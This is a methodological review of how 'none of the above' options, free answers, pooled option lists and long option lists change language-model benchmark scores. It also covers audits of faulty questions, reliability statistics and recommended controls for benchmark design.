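About 85% of the errors of ordinary multiple choice were marks for questions that the model couldn't answer freely.

Chandak and colleagues think that adding NOTA amounts to the test in the middle row, because it forces a model to judge each option on its own. In that test, a model gets the mark only if it accepts the correct option and rejects all the others. The comparison isn't exact, since a NOTA question still shows all the options together and a model can still just pick the best match. The model's accuracy was about 50% on the middle-row test and 52% with free answers, but π was only 0.43, so the two methods must have disagreed on more than a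 quarter of the questions. A NOTA score could likewise match a free-answer score even if the two methods disagree on many individual questions.

How much the options help depends on the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy dropped by more than 20% when Chandak and colleagues removed the options, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 2 points on MedQA in tests by Cocchieri and colleagues. It also depends on the model, and a model that copes well when the correct answer is missing can still rely heavily on the options. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the smallest relative drop when Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced every correct answer with NOTA, yet it fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro rankings when models had to answer freely.

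Free answers only work for questions that have one definite answer without a list of options, and many don't. Two annotators kept 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. For MMLU-Pro, an automatic filter first removed more than half of the questions, and the annotators then kept 493 of a sample of 800. Law, psychology and history lost the most questions. Law was also among the subjects where NOTA lowered scores most in the tests by Tam and colleagues, and with so many law questions removed, free answers can't do much to explain why.

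Chandak and colleagues also noticed that models write more when they are given options. A model typically solves the problem first and then looks for its answer among the options. If the answer isn't there, the model tries again or checks the options one by one. This is sensible on an ordinary question, where a missing answer means that the model has made a mistake. On a NOTA-keyed question, rechecking can lead a model to abandon a correct answer, as GPT-5 mini did when it calculated 1.58198 and chose 1.618.

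### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

Raman and colleagues varied when models saw the options. In one condition, a model saw the question and options together, then reasoned and chose. In another, it saw only the question and gave its own answer. In a two-stage condition, it answered freely, then saw the options and picked one. The first version of the study covers 25 models on 15 benchmarks, and a later version has 27 models.

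Large models that saw the options before reasoning scored 20 to 30 points higher than they did with free answers. When models did all their reasoning before seeing the options, multiple choice remained a good guide to their free-answer performance. Raman and colleagues conclude that reasoning models exploit the options. Their measure of exploitation allows for blind guessing, and with k options it comes to

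E = A(options) − [A(free) + (1 − A(free)) / k]

where A is accuracy. The part in square brackets is the score expected from a model that uses the options only to guess blindly when it has no answer.

The exploitation measure counts ordinary partial knowledge as well as test-taking tricks. The partial eliminator in the worked example can answer 60 of 100 questions freely and scores 80 with the options. Blind guessing on the rest would have raised its score from 60 to 70, so its exploitation is 10 points. If it could recognise but not produce 20 of those 60 answers, it would still score 80 with the options, but its free score would be 40 and blind guessing would raise that only to 55. Its exploitation would then be 25 points, even though it uses no tricks.

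Marking is another problem, because a program had to find and check the free answers. The program rounds the recorded answer to as many significant figures as the model gave, so a model that writes 3.1416 when the recorded answer is 3.14 could lose the mark. With options, it would pick 3.14. Raman and colleagues looked at questions that a model got right with options after the program had marked its free answer wrong. The model had picked the option nearest to its free answer in 21% of these cases for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 86% for Gemma-3-12B. In some of these cases the model had made a small arithmetic error that the options helped it correct, and in others its free answer may have been right.

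Raman and colleagues partly addressed this by also giving credit, for models that could pick a letter without further reasoning, if either the free answer or the letter chosen afterwards was correct. The three largest ordinary models still did better when they saw the options first, and so did the Qwen3 reasoning models with reasoning switched off in the second stage. Strict marking can't easily explain that, because a model with the right answer could still earn the mark by choosing its letter. So the options helped these models reason, though the result doesn't show whether the help came from cues in the wording or from knowledge that rules out a distractor.

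### NOTA in the second stage

In another version of the two-stage test, "none of the above" replaced one option in the second stage and was meant to be correct in one question out of k. Most models lost 10 to 20 points. These reasoning models could still reason about the options after giving their free answer, so a ban on doing so doesn't explain the loss.

The hit and false-alarm rates for DeepSeek-R1-70B used as an example earlier come from this test and show that the model was clearly reluctant to choose NOTA. The table compares them with the rates of other models in the study. Its last column, from the test without NOTA, shows how often a model gave the right free answer and then picked a wrong letter.

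| Model | NOTA when correct | NOTA when wrong | d′ | Criterion | Right answer, wrong letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 58% | 6% | 1.76 | 0.68 | 4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 46% | 10% | 1.18 | 0.69 | 9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37% | 16% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 21% | 0.34 | 0.64 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27% | 73% | −1.23 | 0.00 | 68% |

The first four models have almost the same criterion, but their d′ ranges from 0.34 to 1.76. DeepSeek-R1-70B scored higher than Mistral-7B because it was better at identifying which lists lacked the answer; by this measure, its bias against choosing NOTA was no weaker. The criterion was between about 0.6 and 0.8 for 11 of the 16 models with published rates. If these rates are right, the bias lowers nearly every model's score but explains little of the difference between models.

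Some of the rates are hard to believe, however. Qwen2.5-32B chose NOTA far more often when NOTA was wrong than when it was correct, and an ordinary weakness in reasoning would not produce that pattern. The model also picked a wrong letter after most of its correct free answers, so most likely it failed to connect answers with letters, or the program misread its replies. DeepSeek-R1-70B's rates have a smaller problem. They imply that NOTA was correct on about 38% of its questions, when the design called for a quarter or less.

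Raman and colleagues also acknowledge that some questions may have no clearly correct answer, so a model may sometimes have had good reason to choose one of the remaining options over NOTA.

### Pooling the options of several questions

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* introduces a way to lengthen the list of options without writing new ones. It combines the options from several questions about the same passage into one list. The model must then match each question to its answer, using each option only once. Five questions with four options each produce a list of 20.

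With N questions and M options in the pool, the chance of matching every question correctly by blind guessing is

(M − N)! / M!

The first guess has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, the second has a 1 in 19 chance if the first was right, and so on, down to 1 in 16 for the fifth. The chance of guessing all five correctly is therefore about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 for five separate four-option questions.

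The researchers call the difference between a model's ordinary accuracy and its pooled accuracy the "elimination credit". They argue that writers make distractors plausible only for the question they belong to, so a model can get an ordinary question right by ruling out a few options. A pool also includes the answers to neighbouring questions. The last column of the table is from a control that replaces every wrong option in the pool with the correct answer to a question about another passage.

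| Model, on QuALITY | Ordinary | Pooled | Elimination credit | Unrelated pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 0.03 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6% | 87.3% | 0.04 | 97.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 74.6% | 0.12 | 91.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 0.20 | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 0.24 | 76.1% |

Every model did worse with the pooled options, and the weaker ones generally lost more accuracy. With the unrelated options, every model did at least as well as on ordinary questions. The researchers take this as proof that reading a long list and answering five questions at once does not lower accuracy, and that models do worse only when the list contains plausible wrong options.

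### Is the loss really credit for elimination?

Part of the 24-point drop in Qwen2.5-7B's score comes from losing credit for lucky guesses. If the model knew some answers and guessed blindly at the rest, its score of 70.4% with four options would mean that it knew about 60.5% of the answers. In a pool of 20, its guesses would succeed 5% of the time instead of 25%, and its score would fall to 62.5%, a loss of about 8 points.

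The other 16 points could come from losing the chance to eliminate distractors, but pooling also adds tempting wrong answers, which would lower the score of even a solver that never eliminates anything. The solver in the earlier plausibility model, which picks the most plausible option, got 82% of four-option questions right. With 19 equally tempting distractors, it gets 56%. Its knowledge and method are the same, but there are more chances for a distractor to look better than the key.

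Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers fit this explanation. When it chose from the four options written for the question, it was right 90.2% of the time, close to its ordinary score of 91.6%. Its total loss was 4.3 points, and the figures imply that about 3% of its answers were options written for another question. These choices explain most of the loss, and the researchers also attribute it to them. For the models as a group, though, the original distractors remained more attractive than the added ones, since 82–97% of each model's choices were among the question's own four options.

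The researchers reply that a model that recognises the right answer won't choose another one, however many the pool contains. This is true of a model that is certain of its answer, except in the few cases where a second option in the pool is also correct. But recognition comes in degrees. A student may know enough about a story to prefer the right explanation to three wrong ones, and still hesitate when a fourth wrong one comes from the same story. It seems wrong to call the student's original mark a credit for elimination, because the student chose the right explanation on its merits. Elsewhere the researchers describe pooled accuracy as a measure of how well a model recognises its answers among plausible alternatives, which fits the evidence better.

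The control with unrelated options also has a flaw. It removes the question's own distractors, which makes the task much easier and could hide any drop in scores from handling five questions at once. A better test would keep the question's own four options and add unrelated ones. The researchers did something close to this with GPQA, which has no passages, by grouping questions from different branches of science. Five models averaged 35.9% on the ordinary questions, 29.3% with related questions pooled and 31.7% with questions from different branches. Most of the loss remained when the added options came from another field. A second random grouping of questions on QuALITY could shift a score by up to 3 points, so these differences are too small to settle the matter, but the format itself may lower scores.

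All these models answered with little or no reasoning. A model that reasons at length could check a tempting option against the passage before choosing it, so the credit may be smaller for models as people normally use them.

### "None" as an option, an instruction or part of a pool

The same study removed two of the five correct answers from each QuALITY group and tested three ways of letting models decline to answer. The first listed "none" as an option on each separate question. The second left that option out and told models to write "none" if the answer was missing. The third gave the same instruction for the pooled list. All three used the same questions and removed the same answers. The table shows how often models still gave an answer when the correct one had been removed.

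| Model | "None" printed | "None" permitted | "None" permitted in a pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12% | 17% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24% | 30% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 57% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 98% | almost 100% |

Qwen3-8B detected more than half of the missing answers when "none" was one of the options, but a researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that it can't detect them at all. On separate questions, listing "none" as an option made a much bigger difference to the Qwen models in the table than to the Gemini models, which mostly declined to pick an answer even when only the instruction allowed it.

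Printing "none" as an option also led most models to reject more lists that did contain the answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly declined 16% of the answerable questions with the printed option and 5% in the pool. The pool made it much less willing to decline (its criterion was 1.1, compared with 0.1 with the printed option) and worse at detecting missing answers (its d′ was 1.2, compared with 1.7), as expected if the neighbouring questions supply plausible substitutes.

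Even the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had more trouble outside reading tests. It answered 17% of the questions whose answers were missing in the QuALITY pools, 31% in the MMLU-Pro pools and 38% in the GPQA pools. Of the three, only QuALITY supplies a passage to check the options against.

### Up to 100 options

If extra distractors cause the loss in accuracy, the loss should keep growing as the list gets longer. On QuALITY it grew slowly. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 70% with three questions in a pool to 64% with six, which doubled the list from 12 options to 24.

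Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked five models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of up to 100 sentences. They used the same 30 faulty sentences throughout and drew 1,000 different sets of correct sentences for each. The table gives results for the harder of their two pools of correct sentences. The last column gives the plausibility model's prediction when each model's ability is set from its four-option score and only the number of distractors changes.

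| Model | 4 options | 100 options | Predicted for 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 72% | 77% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89% | 57% | 46% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 93% | 21% | 56% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81% | 14% | 30% |

Lee and Son conclude that good scores on short lists can overstate a model's competence. The prediction suggests a milder conclusion for the first three models, which did about as well with 100 options as one would expect if their knowledge were unchanged and they had 96 more chances to make a mistake. A.X-4.0 did better than predicted. The prediction is rough because it treats all 30 faulty sentences as equally hard to spot.

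The other two models did much worse than predicted, and the positions of their answers help explain why. With 100 options, HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first ten sentences about 53 percentage points more often than the faulty sentence appeared there. The excess was 31 points for EXAONE 4.0 and no more than 3 points for any of the remaining three models. HyperCLOVA X Think and EXAONE 4.0 seem to have stopped comparing the whole list and picked a sentence near the top.

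The number of options matters less than how hard they are to tell apart. Gemini 3 Pro still scored 99% and A.X-4.0 scored 95% with 100 options from the easier pool of sentences. Prompt length wasn't the main problem for most models either. When Lee and Son padded the prompts with irrelevant text, the scores of the Gemini models and A.X-4.0 varied by less than 14 points between kinds of padding. HyperCLOVA X Think was again an exception, losing as much as 48 points when the padding was in English.

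Every list in this experiment contained the right answer, so the results apply to choosing among many options, not to rejecting them all. The task was also unusually narrow, because a model checking spelling can judge each sentence separately, while a question about medicine or law may require it to compare the options.

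## Whether the altered questions measure the same thing

A model can lose a mark on a NOTA-keyed question without making a mistake if one of the remaining options is also a reasonable answer. Even when NOTA is the only correct option, the altered question may test more than the knowledge the original tested.

### Questions with a second-best answer

Tam and colleagues give an example from MMLU. The question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The options are zygote, blastocyst, embryo and fetus, and the key is "fetus". If NOTA replaces the key, "embryo" becomes the closest term, because an embryo is the stage just before a fetus. A strict examiner could defend NOTA because the description fits only the later stage, but a lenient one could accept "embryo". People often use that word loosely, so a model that picks it may still know exactly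 what a fetus is.

The problem is less debatable for best-answer questions, in which several options are defensible and the correct answer is only the best of them. An MMLU question about direct current offers both "in one direction" and "steadily in one direction", so if either is removed, the other is still a defensible answer. A nurse choosing between cannulas (thin tubes for a vein) of gauge 18, 20, 22 and 24 would take the next size if the best one were missing.

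Elhady and colleagues leave best-answer questions unchanged in WiCkeD, using a classifier to find them. The classifier caught 98.9% of the ones they had identified by hand. From this they conclude that about 1.1% of WiCkeD's questions are faulty, which is too high. The 1.1% is the share of best-answer questions that the classifier missed. Best-answer questions make up only about a sixth of MMLU, so the missed ones are about 0.2% of the benchmark, and NOTA replaces the key in only a quarter of those.

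### How often the replacement fails

Five groups of researchers have checked how many questions would be unsuitable or ambiguous, with very different results.

| Audit | Questions | Share that failed | Reason for failing a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bedi and colleagues | 100 from MedQA | 32% | NOTA was not clearly correct |
| Elhady and colleagues | Sample of MMLU | 17.3% | Another option becomes correct without the key |
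| Elhady and colleagues | Sample of MMLU-Pro | 12.3% | Same |
| Kim and Jung | 400 from MMLU | 15% | Wrong key, or another option may be correct |
| Kim and Jung | 1,237 in mathematics from MMLU-Pro | 9.6% | Same |
| Tam and colleagues | MMLU, science subjects | 27% | No single exact answer, or options form a progression |
| Tam and colleagues | MMLU, social sciences | 50% | Same |
| *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* | 1,500 from QuALITY | 7.5% | Another option in a pool of up to 20 also answers the question |

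Three of the audits covered MMLU. They rejected 15%, 17% and about 40% of its questions, the last figure being an average over subjects. Since the benchmark was the same, most of the variation in these rates must come from differences in the criteria and the judges.

Tam and colleagues had the strictest rules. They required a single exact answer that anyone could verify, and used GPT-4o to apply the rules. It rejected a question about why a legal philosopher has been called a "naive empiricist", because the answer is a matter of interpretation. It also rejected one about why a Mars rover was tilted towards the north, partly because the options didn't cover every possible reason. That is a poor ground for rejection, since NOTA can be correct even when the options leave out possible answers. Some of the discarded questions were probably usable.

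Elhady and colleagues checked only whether another option would become correct if the key were missing. Kim and Jung also rejected questions with a wrong key, which account for 26 of the 60 MMLU questions they excluded. Without those 26, their exclusion rate would be 8.5%, half of what Elhady and colleagues found. ChatGPT and Gemini flagged suspect questions for the researchers to review, so a problem that neither model flagged may have stayed in the test.

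The 7.5% figure for QuALITY is a poor estimate of how often NOTA would fail on that test. Three screening models saw the key and were asked to name any other option that also answered the question, and a question was flagged if at least two of them named one. The figure could be too low because the models weren't asked to look for options that would become the best answer only once the key was removed. It could also be too high because in 36 of the 113 flagged cases the rival option was the correct answer to a neighbouring question, which an ordinary list of options wouldn't contain.

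The failure rate was high in medicine too, where 32 of Bedi and colleagues' 100 questions failed. They don't say why, but a likely reason is that MedQA questions call for the "most appropriate" option. Because the sample was only 100 questions, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 42%.

### What a perfect solver would score

Sánchez Salido and colleagues used a script to remove questions whose options already included phrases such as "none of the above" or "all of the above". They describe the other options as wrong "by design" and didn't check that this was true. The script would keep the fetus question.

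Suppose that 17.3% of the questions in their altered MMLU are best-answer questions, the same share that Elhady and colleagues found. A solver that knows everything and sensibly picks the best remaining option on those questions would score 82.7%. If it chose NOTA on half of them, it would score about 91%. In both cases, the questions would account for the entire loss.

This matters most for the best models. If o3-mini, the strongest model, did as well on the original best-answer questions as on the rest, and then picked the next-best option every time, it would lose about 15 points of its 24-point drop this way. Under the same assumptions, the average model would lose about 11 points of its 36-point drop. Faulty questions could explain much of o3-mini's drop but less than a third of the average model's, and they can't explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo scored only 9%.

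The psychology questions in the private university-entrance set are a useful check. In English, o3-mini's chance-corrected score fell from 0.85 to 0.26, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.86 to 0.68. Both models answered the same altered questions, so flaws in those questions can't easily explain such a difference between them. Comparisons with the original scores are less reliable, because nearly all of the original questions already had "None of the other answers" as a fourth option. The researchers removed it before replacing the correct answer, which left the altered questions with one option fewer. They also discarded questions where that option had been correct, but kept them in the original score.

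Kim and Jung's results before and after filtering show how much faulty questions can add to the apparent failure rate. After the deletion, GPT-5 chose an option on 17.5% of all 1,237 mathematics questions, but on only 11.6% of the 1,118 that passed the filter. These figures imply that it chose an option on nearly three-quarters of the rejected questions, and that these cases made up about 40% of its apparent failures. For the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano, rejected questions made up only about 15% of apparent failures. One rejected question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The key was "1:04", but "15:60" was also on the list, so a model that chose it after the deletion would have been right.

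### When the original key is wrong

A wrong answer key can make someone who knows the correct answer lose the mark on both versions of a question. Tam and colleagues print a question about how many countries are likely to have nuclear weapons, with "fewer than 7" marked as the answer. Nine countries have them, so "between 8 and 15" is correct. Someone who knows this loses the mark on the original, and loses it again when NOTA replaces "fewer than 7" as the keyed answer, because "between 8 and 15" is still on the list and they pick it.

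A wrong key therefore lowers both scores without adding to the drop, at least for a solver who knows the answer. The exception is a question that never had a correct option, because NOTA becomes the correct answer when it replaces the key. A wrong key can also reward memorisation. A model that has memorised "fewer than 7" gets the mark on the original question, and on the altered one too if it notices that the memorised answer is missing.

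Kim and Jung audited 400 MMLU questions and found 26 wrong keys and 34 questions with another option that might be correct. Suppose the right answer is among the options in all 26 cases, and a perfect solver chooses the keyed answer whenever it is defensible. The solver would score 93.5% on the original questions and 85% after "none of the above" replaced the keyed answers, a drop of 8.5 points even though it made no mistakes.

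### An impossible agreement figure

Tam and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgements of suitability against a person's on 200 questions. They report that the two agreed on 72.4% of the questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Both figures can't be right. Kappa corrects the observed agreement, p, for the agreement e that would arise by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so it can't be higher than the agreement itself. If both judges accepted about 60% of the questions, chance alone would make them agree on 52%. Agreement of 72.4% would then give a kappa of about 0.43, which is mediocre, and a kappa of 0.82 would require agreement of about 91%. Agreement on exactly 72.4% of 200 questions is also impossible, because that would be 144.8 questions. The numbers are the same in the preprint and the published version.

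The difference matters because the researchers used these labels to build their test. Suppose GPT-4o accepted 60% of the questions, and half of the disagreements were questions that it accepted and the person rejected. The person would then have rejected 23% of the questions in the test if the agreement figure is right, or about 7% if the kappa is right. Even the higher rate would explain less than half of the 39-point average drop, so the main finding holds, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

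### Evidence that a test measures what it should

Even if every faulty question were removed, the altered questions might not measure the same ability as the originals. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability it is meant to measure. With a team of 29 experts, they reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity.

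To judge what a test measures, developers usually look at the content of the questions, how people answer them, how the questions relate statistically to each other, and how the scores relate to other measures. Changing one line of a question can affect all of these.

Removing unsuitable questions changes what the test covers. If a test began with equal numbers of science and social science questions, the filter used by Tam and colleagues would leave it with about 60% science. The remaining social science questions would also lean towards facts and definitions, because questions can be excluded for requiring interpretation. In the subjects that lost more than half of their questions, the researchers compared models' scores before and after filtering and found a correlation of 0.61, which they call high. But the two sets of scores share only about 37% of their variance, so the filtered questions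 are not a close substitute for the full set.

It is harder to observe how models answer. Tam and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-4o mini gave to the option it chose. On average, this fell by 0.03 when NOTA was the key and didn't change when NOTA was a distractor. In college mathematics it rose slightly, and it rose by 0.048 on the questions the model got right. The researchers suggest that a solver who calculates an answer and can't find it on the list can be sure of NOTA. That may be true of mathematics in general, but for this measurement they prompted the model to answer immediately, so it had no chance to write out a calculation.

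It is also hard to tell what mistake led someone to choose NOTA wrongly. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, requires question writers to base every wrong option on a specific mistake they can name, and it bans catch-all options such as "none applies" for this reason. A student who wrongly picks NOTA could have made almost any mistake, whereas one who picks "embryo" has probably confused two stages of development.

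### Discrimination and reliability

For the statistical evidence, Tam and colleagues calculated two standard measures. The discrimination index of a question compares the best 27% of test-takers with the worst 27%:

D = (U − L) / N

U and L are the numbers in the top and bottom groups who answer correctly, and N is the size of each group. KR-20, a measure of reliability, estimates how consistently k questions measure the same thing:

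KR-20 = k / (k − 1) × [1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / σ²]

Here pᵢ is the share of test-takers who get question i right, and σ² is the variance of their total scores. KR-20 is high when the same test-takers tend to do well on every question.

| Subjects | D, original | D, NOTA-keyed | D, NOTA-distractor | KR-20, original | KR-20, NOTA-keyed | KR-20, NOTA-distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
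| Science | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Social sciences | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Humanities | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Other | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The altered questions separated strong models from weak ones better than the originals did, unlike in Klapproth's experiment with students. Reliability stayed high, and the only statistically significant fall was in the humanities. Tam and colleagues conclude that the change preserves the quality of the test.

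Discrimination rose partly because replacing the correct answer made the questions harder. Many of the original MMLU questions were easy for these models, and an easy question can't have a high discrimination index. If 26 of 28 models answer a question correctly, only two fail, and even if both are among the bottom eight, the index can't be higher than 2/8, or 0.25. If only half of the models answer correctly, the index can reach 1.

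High reliability shows that the questions measure something consistently, but not that they measure knowledge. For example, 28 models could have the same knowledge and differ only in how readily they choose NOTA. Suppose seven of them choose it on 10% of questions, seven on 30%, seven on 50% and seven on 70%. On a test of 100 NOTA-keyed questions, they would average 40%, so Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) would be 24. The variance of their total scores would be about 519, giving a KR-20 of 0.96. That is as high as any NOTA-keyed figure in the table, even though knowledge has no effect on the scores. The discrimination index would also be high, because the top group would consist of the models that choose NOTA most often.

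### What the rankings can show

Scores on the original questions correlated at 0.86 with scores on the NOTA-keyed questions and at 0.99 with scores on the NOTA-distractor questions. The 0.99 correlation is good evidence that adding NOTA as a wrong option barely changes what the test measures. The 0.86 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that the test still measures the same thing when NOTA is the correct answer.

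The 28 models ranged from about 1 billion to 671 billion parameters, and their original scores ranged from 25% to 93%. Almost any two tests of language ability would rank models this varied in a similar order. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied the usual statistical methods for finding the abilities behind test scores to a large set of leaderboard results, and the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size. Two benchmarks can therefore agree because large models do better on both, even if the benchmarks measure different abilities.

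Looking only at models with similar scores reduces the effect. Among the ten models that did best on the original questions, the correlation between original and NOTA-keyed scores is about 0.69 in the published results. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the lower figure suggests that the altered test measures something the original doesn't.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* has a clearer example of models that answer questions equally well but differ in how well they detect missing answers. In the pools with missing answers, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were both 75% accurate on the questions that still had an answer. On the questions whose answer was missing, Flash-Lite wrongly gave an answer 70% of the time, compared with 28% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some of that gap comes from a difference in willingness to decline, since Flash-Lite also declined fewer answerable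 questions, and some comes from a difference in detecting missing answers.

### What training on NOTA questions changed

If the altered questions measured only knowledge, a model shouldn't be able to improve on them without learning more about the subject. Tam and colleagues tested something close to this by training Llama-3-8B on 4,650 MMLU training questions, each in its original, NOTA-keyed and NOTA-distractor form. The model generated eight answers to each version, and they kept the sets that contained both right and wrong answers. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate correct answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. For comparison, they trained the same model on questions without NOTA.

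| Test questions | Trained without NOTA | Fine-tuned with NOTA | DPO with NOTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| NOTA-keyed | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| NOTA-distractor | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |

DPO doubled the score on NOTA-keyed questions but left the score on the originals almost unchanged, so the model hadn't learned much more about law or chemistry. It also lost 9 points on the NOTA-distractor questions, as you would expect if it had become more likely to choose NOTA whether or not NOTA was correct. Tam and colleagues found that the comparison model avoided NOTA. This helped when NOTA was a distractor, because the model was in effect choosing among three options instead of four.

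The gain from DPO depends on the mix of questions. If NOTA is the correct answer to half of the questions and a wrong option in the other half, DPO raises the average from 46% to 56%. If NOTA is correct on a quarter of them, as when it replaces one of four options at random, the average rises only from 55.2% to 55.5%.

The researchers don't report how often the model wrongly chose NOTA, so its d′ and criterion are unknown. Suppose it did so on 5% of the NOTA-distractor questions before the training, and that the whole drop in its accuracy on those questions came from wrongly choosing NOTA more often, which would raise the rate to 14%. Its d′ would then rise only from 1.1 to 1.3, while its criterion would fall from 1.1 to 0.4. Most of the change would be a lower threshold for choosing NOTA.

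DPO probably also made the model somewhat better at detecting that the correct answer was missing. The DPO model scored 8 points higher than the supervised fine-tuning model on NOTA-keyed questions and almost as high on NOTA-distractor questions. If DPO had only made the model more likely to choose NOTA, it would have chosen NOTA wrongly more often than it did.

The new habit carried over to GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions. DPO raised the score there from 18% to 39% when NOTA was correct and lowered it from 39% to 30% when NOTA was wrong. Tam and colleagues describe this as an improvement that generalises. The effect does generalise, but much of it seems to be a readiness to choose NOTA. On a test where NOTA is usually wrong, that readiness is no more useful than reluctance to choose it.

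### A stricter test, or a second ability?

Bedi and colleagues assume that the altered questions measure the same thing as the originals, because the clinical reasoning is unchanged. Sánchez Salido and colleagues go further and treat the altered score as a better indication of what a model knows. A reasonable argument for this is that ordinary multiple choice gives credit to people who only half know the answer, and a test that removes this credit could measure the same knowledge more strictly. Someone who knows that Korea's currency is the won should notice that it isn't among the options. o3-mini's results in mathematics fit this argument well, since its chance-corrected score was 0.98 before and after the change.

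Kim and Jung argue instead that choosing an answer and rejecting a list are different capabilities. On this view, a question whose correct answer is "none of the above" tests both knowledge of the subject and the ability to decide that no option is good enough. For example, a model that knows what a fetus is must still judge how close a term has to be to count as correct.

If the altered test is only a stricter measure of knowledge, changing the wording of the NOTA option shouldn't matter much, and training shouldn't raise the score without adding knowledge. Yet Llama's score ranged from 13% to 32% depending on the wording, and doubled with training. The score on a stricter test should also be closer than the original score to what models get without any options. But in the medical results from Cocchieri and colleagues, the original score differed from the score without options by an average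 of 5 points for the six models in the earlier table, while the NOTA-keyed score differed from it by 39. On other benchmarks, options inflate the original score much more, so this comparison might turn out differently there.

The second position fits the evidence better outside mathematics. The altered questions are still useful there, because recognising that a list contains no right answer is a useful ability that a benchmark can measure, as long as nobody reports the result as a purer measure of ability in medicine or law. The two positions differ little for calculation questions, where a solver can find the answer first and then check exactly whether it is on the list.

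### Controls for a sound design

The first requirement is an audit of the altered questions. At least two people who know the subject should review each one without seeing each other's verdicts, checking that the original key is right and that none of the remaining options is defensible. They should report how often they agreed and why they rejected questions. Models can help find suspect questions, but a person should also check a sample of those that no model flagged. Both the original and the altered scores should then come only from the questions that passed.

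Keeping only questions that a model has already answered correctly partly replaces an audit. It removes most questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that gets the right answer won't match the key, but it leaves in questions with two correct options. Among the mathematics questions GPT-5 had reliably solved, it still chose an option on 13.5% before Kim and Jung filtered the set and 10.2% afterwards.

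Each question should appear in four forms: without options, with its original options, with NOTA as the key, and with NOTA as a distractor. People learn from answering the same question repeatedly, so Jang and colleagues had to rotate their Swahili words between conditions. Models don't have this problem if each query is separate. If a model answers a question correctly without options, ignorance can't explain a failure on the other forms. On such questions, the rates at which the model chooses NOTA correctly and incorrectly show whether it can tell lists that contain the right answer from lists that don't, and how willing it is to reject a list.

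Bean and colleagues recommend separate tests for skills such as following a required format, so that these skills don't distort the main score. For NOTA questions, that means trying several wordings of the option and letting models write out their reasoning. Easy questions with no correct answer listed, such as sums without the right total, would show whether a model understands that it may reject every option. Researchers also need to report how the model could reject the options, because a printed "none" option can halve the rate of wrong answers compared with an instruction that only permits that response.

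They also recommend reporting the uncertainty of every score. Only 16% of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on a 68-question test and about 3 points on a 1,000-question test. Experts in the subject should take the same altered test, so that researchers can compare a model's drop in score with an expert's.
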